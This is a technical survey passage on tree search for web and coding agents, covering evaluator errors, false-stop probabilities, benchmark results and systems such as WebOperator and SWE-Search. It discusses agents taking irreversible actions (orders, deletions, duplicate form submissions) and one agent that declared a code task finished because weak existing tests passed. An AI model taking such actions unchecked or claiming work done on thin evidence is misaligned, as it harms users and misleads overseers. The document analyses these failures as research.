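
Without search, GPT-4o had a success rate of only 19.8% on VisualWebArena even when it could take 30 actions, so longer attempts did not explain the gain from search. Search helped most on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 12.7% to 22.2%.

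UCT's convergence theorem does not apply to this search because the theorem requires running averages and a bonus that eventually brings the search back to every action. Here, a page's priority never changes after it enters the list, so one low score can leave everything beneath that page unexplored. The budget of 20 pages also covers little of a tree with five branches per page and five levels, which can contain 3,905 pages below the root. The 2ε argument about wrong choices does apply, but only to comparisons between the chosen page and the other pages the search scored.

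Koh and colleagues varied the evaluator on 200 VisualWebArena tasks:

| Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% |

On the same tasks, a budget of 5 pages gave 32.0% and a budget of 20 gave 37.0%. Using the same evaluator to choose the best of several complete attempts leveled off at about 30%. Widening the tree helped slightly more than deepening it. At depth one, going from three branches to five added 6 points, and then going from depth one to five added another 5.

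The true reward is 0 for every page except a successful one, so it identifies every success but doesn't guide the search toward one. Even with perfect recognition of success, the agent failed on 56.5% of the tasks. Most failures therefore came from gaps in the proposal model's coverage, the limits on depth and budget, and the lack of guidance, rather than from mistaking a wrong page for the goal.

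### Stopping at the first high score

False stops become more likely with every page scored, just as false proofs do with an unreliable checker. If the evaluator mistakes 5% of wrong pages for the goal, and the search scores 20 wrong pages with independent errors, the chance of a false stop is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The table gives this chance for other error rates and budgets. An agent that runs five searches of 20 pages each scores 100 pages.

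| Wrong pages that pass | 5 pages scored | 20 pages scored | 100 pages scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a false stop below 5% over 20 pages, the evaluator may pass at most 0.26% of wrong pages. Two evaluators that each pass 5% of wrong pages would meet this limit if both had to pass a page before the agent stopped and their errors were independent. But errors from two prompts to the same language model are rarely independent.

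Repeated judgments have the same limitation. One example in Koh and colleagues' paper suggests that a page needed a score of 1.0 to end the search, so all 20 judgments had to be "success". A page that the model wrongly judges a success half the time would pass about once in a million tries, but one that it misjudges 99% of the time would pass 82% of the time.

Errors on similar pages also tend to occur together, so the 64% figure is too high for many real searches. In the extreme case, the evaluator accepts every page in 5% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest, so the chance of a false stop is only 5%. In Koh and colleagues' test, success kept rising as the budget grew to 20 pages, so false stops did not cancel the benefit of searching further. Search with the true reward solved 13 more of the 200 tasks than search with GPT-4o's scores. This difference is a rough estimate of how many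 tasks the agent fails because of evaluator errors, and it is probably too low because the true reward does not guide the search.

More recent evaluators for web agents still make many errors. The best model in *WebArbiter* (2026) picked the best of several candidate actions 76.7% of the time on average. If a task required five such choices, and errors were independent and could not be undone, an agent that followed this evaluator would get all five right about 26% of the time.

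### Actions that cannot be undone

Koh and colleagues return to an earlier page by resetting the website to its initial state and repeating the actions that led to the page. The browser's back button is not enough because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Resets can be slow, but *VisualTreeSearch*, a system for displaying such searches, cut the time for one reset from 50 seconds to 2.

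Repeating the actions works only if the website returns to its initial state and responds the same way each time. Researchers can arrange this for a copy of a shop on their own server, but a customer can't reset a real shop. If the jacket agent buys the last blue jacket in size medium on one branch, every other branch will show it as sold out. Deleting a message or submitting an application causes the same problem.

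The theorems on UCT also assume that every simulation starts from the same state, and they require the search to try every available action. On a live website, those actions include "Place order" and "Delete account". Ordinary regret is a better measure than simple regret in this setting because it counts the losses from real trials. But a regret bound still assumes that each trial starts from the same state, which is no longer true after an irreversible mistake.

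Koh and colleagues suggest blocking destructive actions with a classifier or with rules about particular pages. Blocking them altogether would make many tasks impossible, since an agent can't buy a jacket without placing an order.

### WebOperator

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent take destructive actions but tries to postpone them. An action is destructive if it changes persistent state, such as data on the server or in the browser's cookies, and not just temporary state, such as an open menu or a scroll position.

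WebOperator scores an action before performing it, whereas the agent built by Koh and colleagues performs the action first and scores the resulting page. In WebOperator, a language model writes a checklist of subgoals for the task and estimates how far each proposed action would advance them. The search can therefore compare "Place order" with other actions without placing an order.

WebOperator checks for destructive actions both before and after it acts. Beforehand, it flags clicks on most buttons and text entry that ends with the Enter key, but exempts links and buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". Afterward, it examines the requests that the browser sent. A GET request normally only retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

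Only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first check turned out to be destructive, so the check is cautious, but this figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions it misses. The published algorithm treats every action as safe if the user is not logged in, even though many shops let guests place orders. WebOperator would notice such an order only afterwards, when the second check can keep the search tree accurate but can't cancel the purchase.

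WebOperator's search usually tries safe actions first. It can consider flagged actions alongside safe ones once at least two flagged actions are waiting or the list of candidates exceeds its limit, which was four in the experiments. WebOperator also postpones ending the task until the search has found a set number of possible endings. This reduces the risk of stopping at the first high score, but the evaluator may still overrate the highest-scoring ending.

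To return to an earlier page, WebOperator works in a second browser tab:

1. Open the nearest earlier page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh.
2. Repeat the remaining actions from there. Before each one, check that the button or field it uses, and the part of the page around it, match the stored version.
3. If anything differs, close the tab and choose another action. If everything matches, continue in the new tab and close the old one.

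This avoids repeating the whole path, and a failed attempt leaves the original tab unchanged. However, both tabs use the same login and server, so repeating an action that the first check wrongly classified as safe can submit a form twice.

When the second check confirms that an action was destructive, WebOperator discards all earlier pages and makes the current page the new root, so the search no longer relies on pages that may have changed. But if the action was a mistake, the correct path may no longer be available.

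### What the search added

With GPT-4o, WebOperator solved 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. Much of this difference has other causes. WebOperator also rewrites the instructions, rejects invalid actions and retrieves examples from earlier attempts on the same websites. Dihan and colleagues added the components one at a time on 155 tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
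|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action at a time | 47.7% | 74 |
| + only action types that fit the page | 49.0% | 76 |
| + rejection of invalid actions | 53.5% | 83 |
| + several candidate actions | 52.9% | 82 |
| + merging of equivalent actions | 54.2% | 84 |
| + varied prompts | 54.8% | 85 |
| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| + handling of destructive actions, shorter backtracking | 51.6% | 80 |
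| + rules for postponing actions | 58.7% | 91 |
| + testing in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

Plain tree search solved five fewer tasks than the same agent without search. The complete search solved eight more than the agent without search, but with 155 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Handling destructive actions did not change the total, with four more successes on a discussion forum and four fewer on a map site. The map site is read-only, so that drop came from the new backtracking method or from chance.

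The success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of 5 steps per task to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. This budget includes the steps needed to carry out the task, so part of the increase comes from tasks that take more than five steps. About 40% of the successful tasks involved at least one return to an earlier page, which is better evidence that backtracking was useful.

WebOperator succeeded on 63.6% of 129 tasks from real websites, while AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, succeeded on 48.8%. However, AgentOccam did slightly better on Google Search tasks.

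Dihan and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to ending a task wrongly, destructive actions that remove the path to a solution, and ambiguous instructions. Some websites also report errors too late. In one case, the agent filled in an unsuitable field on a forum, completed the rest of the form and received only a general server error when it submitted the post. It could not tell which step had caused the error, so it kept retrying until it failed. On a website whose content changes constantly, every attempt to return to an earlier page may fail, and the agent can then only move forward, as it would without search.

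### Code repositories that can be restored

Software development avoids much of this problem because a program can save every version of a code repository and restore it exactly. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Search*, used such saved versions as the nodes of an MCTS tree. Their system selects the node with the highest

$$V(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}+\alpha e^{-\beta(d-1)}-\gamma\sqrt d,$$

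where V is the estimated value, d is the node's depth, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The first two terms are similar to UCT. The third favors nodes near the root and the fourth penalizes deep ones.

UCT's theorem does not cover this search either. The depth terms do not shrink as a node receives more visits, so they can permanently favor one part of the tree. The search also tries at most three continuations per node and abandons branches after several low scores in a row. When the search returns to a node, the proposal model's input includes the evaluator's written explanations of its scores, which changes the probabilities of the next suggestions.

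The evaluator's explanations can keep an agent from stopping too early. In one example, the agent edited a mathematics library, saw the existing tests pass and declared the task finished. The evaluator gave the decision to finish a score of 0 because the tests missed some cases. The agent went back and wrote new tests, which failed, and then corrected the code.

On the 300 repairs in SWE-bench Lite, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25.7% to 31.0% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 18.0% to 24.7%. Three other models gained about four or five points each. The comparison does not control for computing time, since a search could run for up to 100 iterations. When at least one proposed repair was correct, selecting by the evaluator's average scores yielded a correct one 73% of the time. A debate between language models about the candidates raised this to 84%.

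Restoring the repository undoes only changes inside it. If the agent publishes a package, sends an email or changes a database used by others, it faces the same problem as an agent on a website.

### Searching in predicted pages

An agent can also avoid side effects during search by predicting the web pages its actions would lead to, as WebDreamer does. The search then makes no real purchases by mistake, but the agent may choose a plan that works only on the predicted pages.

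Suppose each predicted step is wrong with probability at most e, whatever happened before it. For a fixed plan of k actions, the predicted and the real outcome can differ only if at least one step is wrong, so the plan's predicted and true chances of success differ by at most

$$k\,e.$$

By the 2ε argument, if an agent picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of success, that plan's true chance is at most 2ke below that of the best plan it considered. For five actions, this is 10 percentage points if e is 1% and 50 points if e is 5%. The bound requires accurate predictions for every plan the search considers, including unusual ones. A search tends to pick plans whose success the model overestimates, just as it tends to pick pages that the evaluator overrates. If 5% of failing plans appear to succeed and the errors are independent, a search that tries 20 failing plans has the same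 64% chance of stopping at one of them.

The agent can limit this damage by performing only the first action of its plan, comparing the real page with the prediction and then planning again. *ActionEngine* (2026) stores its predictions in a map of the website's states and the actions that connect them. A crawler builds the map in advance, and the system corrects it whenever a real attempt reveals an error, such as an outdated or missing link. The correction comes only after the agent has acted on the error, so an irreversible action needs a reliable prediction the first time.

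### The leading web agents in 2026

Agents with and without tree search now achieve similar results on WebArena:

| System | How it chooses actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act | Vote among sampled actions | 75.7% |
| WebTactix, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tree search in parallel tabs | 73.2% |
| OpAgent, with Gemini 3 Pro | Planning and reflection by separate components | 71.6% |
| WebOperator, with GPT-4o | Tree search with postponed actions | 54.6% |

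*WebTactix* tries several actions in parallel tabs, summarizes the resulting pages and keeps the branches it did not choose in case it needs them later. It leads the November 2026 ranking by Steel.dev, which tracks published results. Its listed score of 74.3% leaves out 13 tasks without a valid result, while the 73.2% above counts them as failures. Steel.dev's top 20 does not include cotomi Act.

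*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that samples up to about five actions at each step and performs the most common one. It also splits some tasks into independent parts. Without these two methods, the agent still solved 74.4% of tasks, so most of its performance comes from the model and from how the system presents web pages and past actions. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, the agent solved 80.4% and the people solved 78.2%.

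cotomi Act's lead over WebTactix is not reliable. Oyamada and colleagues corrected the benchmark's automatic scoring by hand because it had accepted some wrong results and rejected some correct ones. The two systems also use different language models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends treating such scores as results for the model and its surrounding software combined.

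A newer benchmark shows how much the software around a model affects its results. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 web applications. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both coding agents with browser tools, tied for first at 62.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 48.0% of the tasks in one coding agent but only 30.3% in a simpler program with different tools for audio and video. The paper describes no tree search in any of these agents. The models reason before each action, then act and respond to what they see.

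An agent that reasons or votes before acting never performs the alternatives it rejects, which is a practical advantage over live search. But voting can't help when the model is more likely to choose the wrong action. If the right action has a probability of 40% and a single wrong one has 60%, a majority of five votes picks the right action 32% of the time. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), voting raised success on one set of web tasks from 86.9% with one sample to 88.0% with ten. With twenty samples, success was 87.8% and the agent used about 21 times as many tokens as with one.

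Tree search could still help in such cases, because it can try the less likely action and observe the result. The rankings do not show whether it does, since they do not include any 2026 model both with and without search. WebArena-Pro would suit that comparison because it restores every application before each task. WebArena keeps changes from one task to the next, so a search that tries many actions could also alter later tasks.
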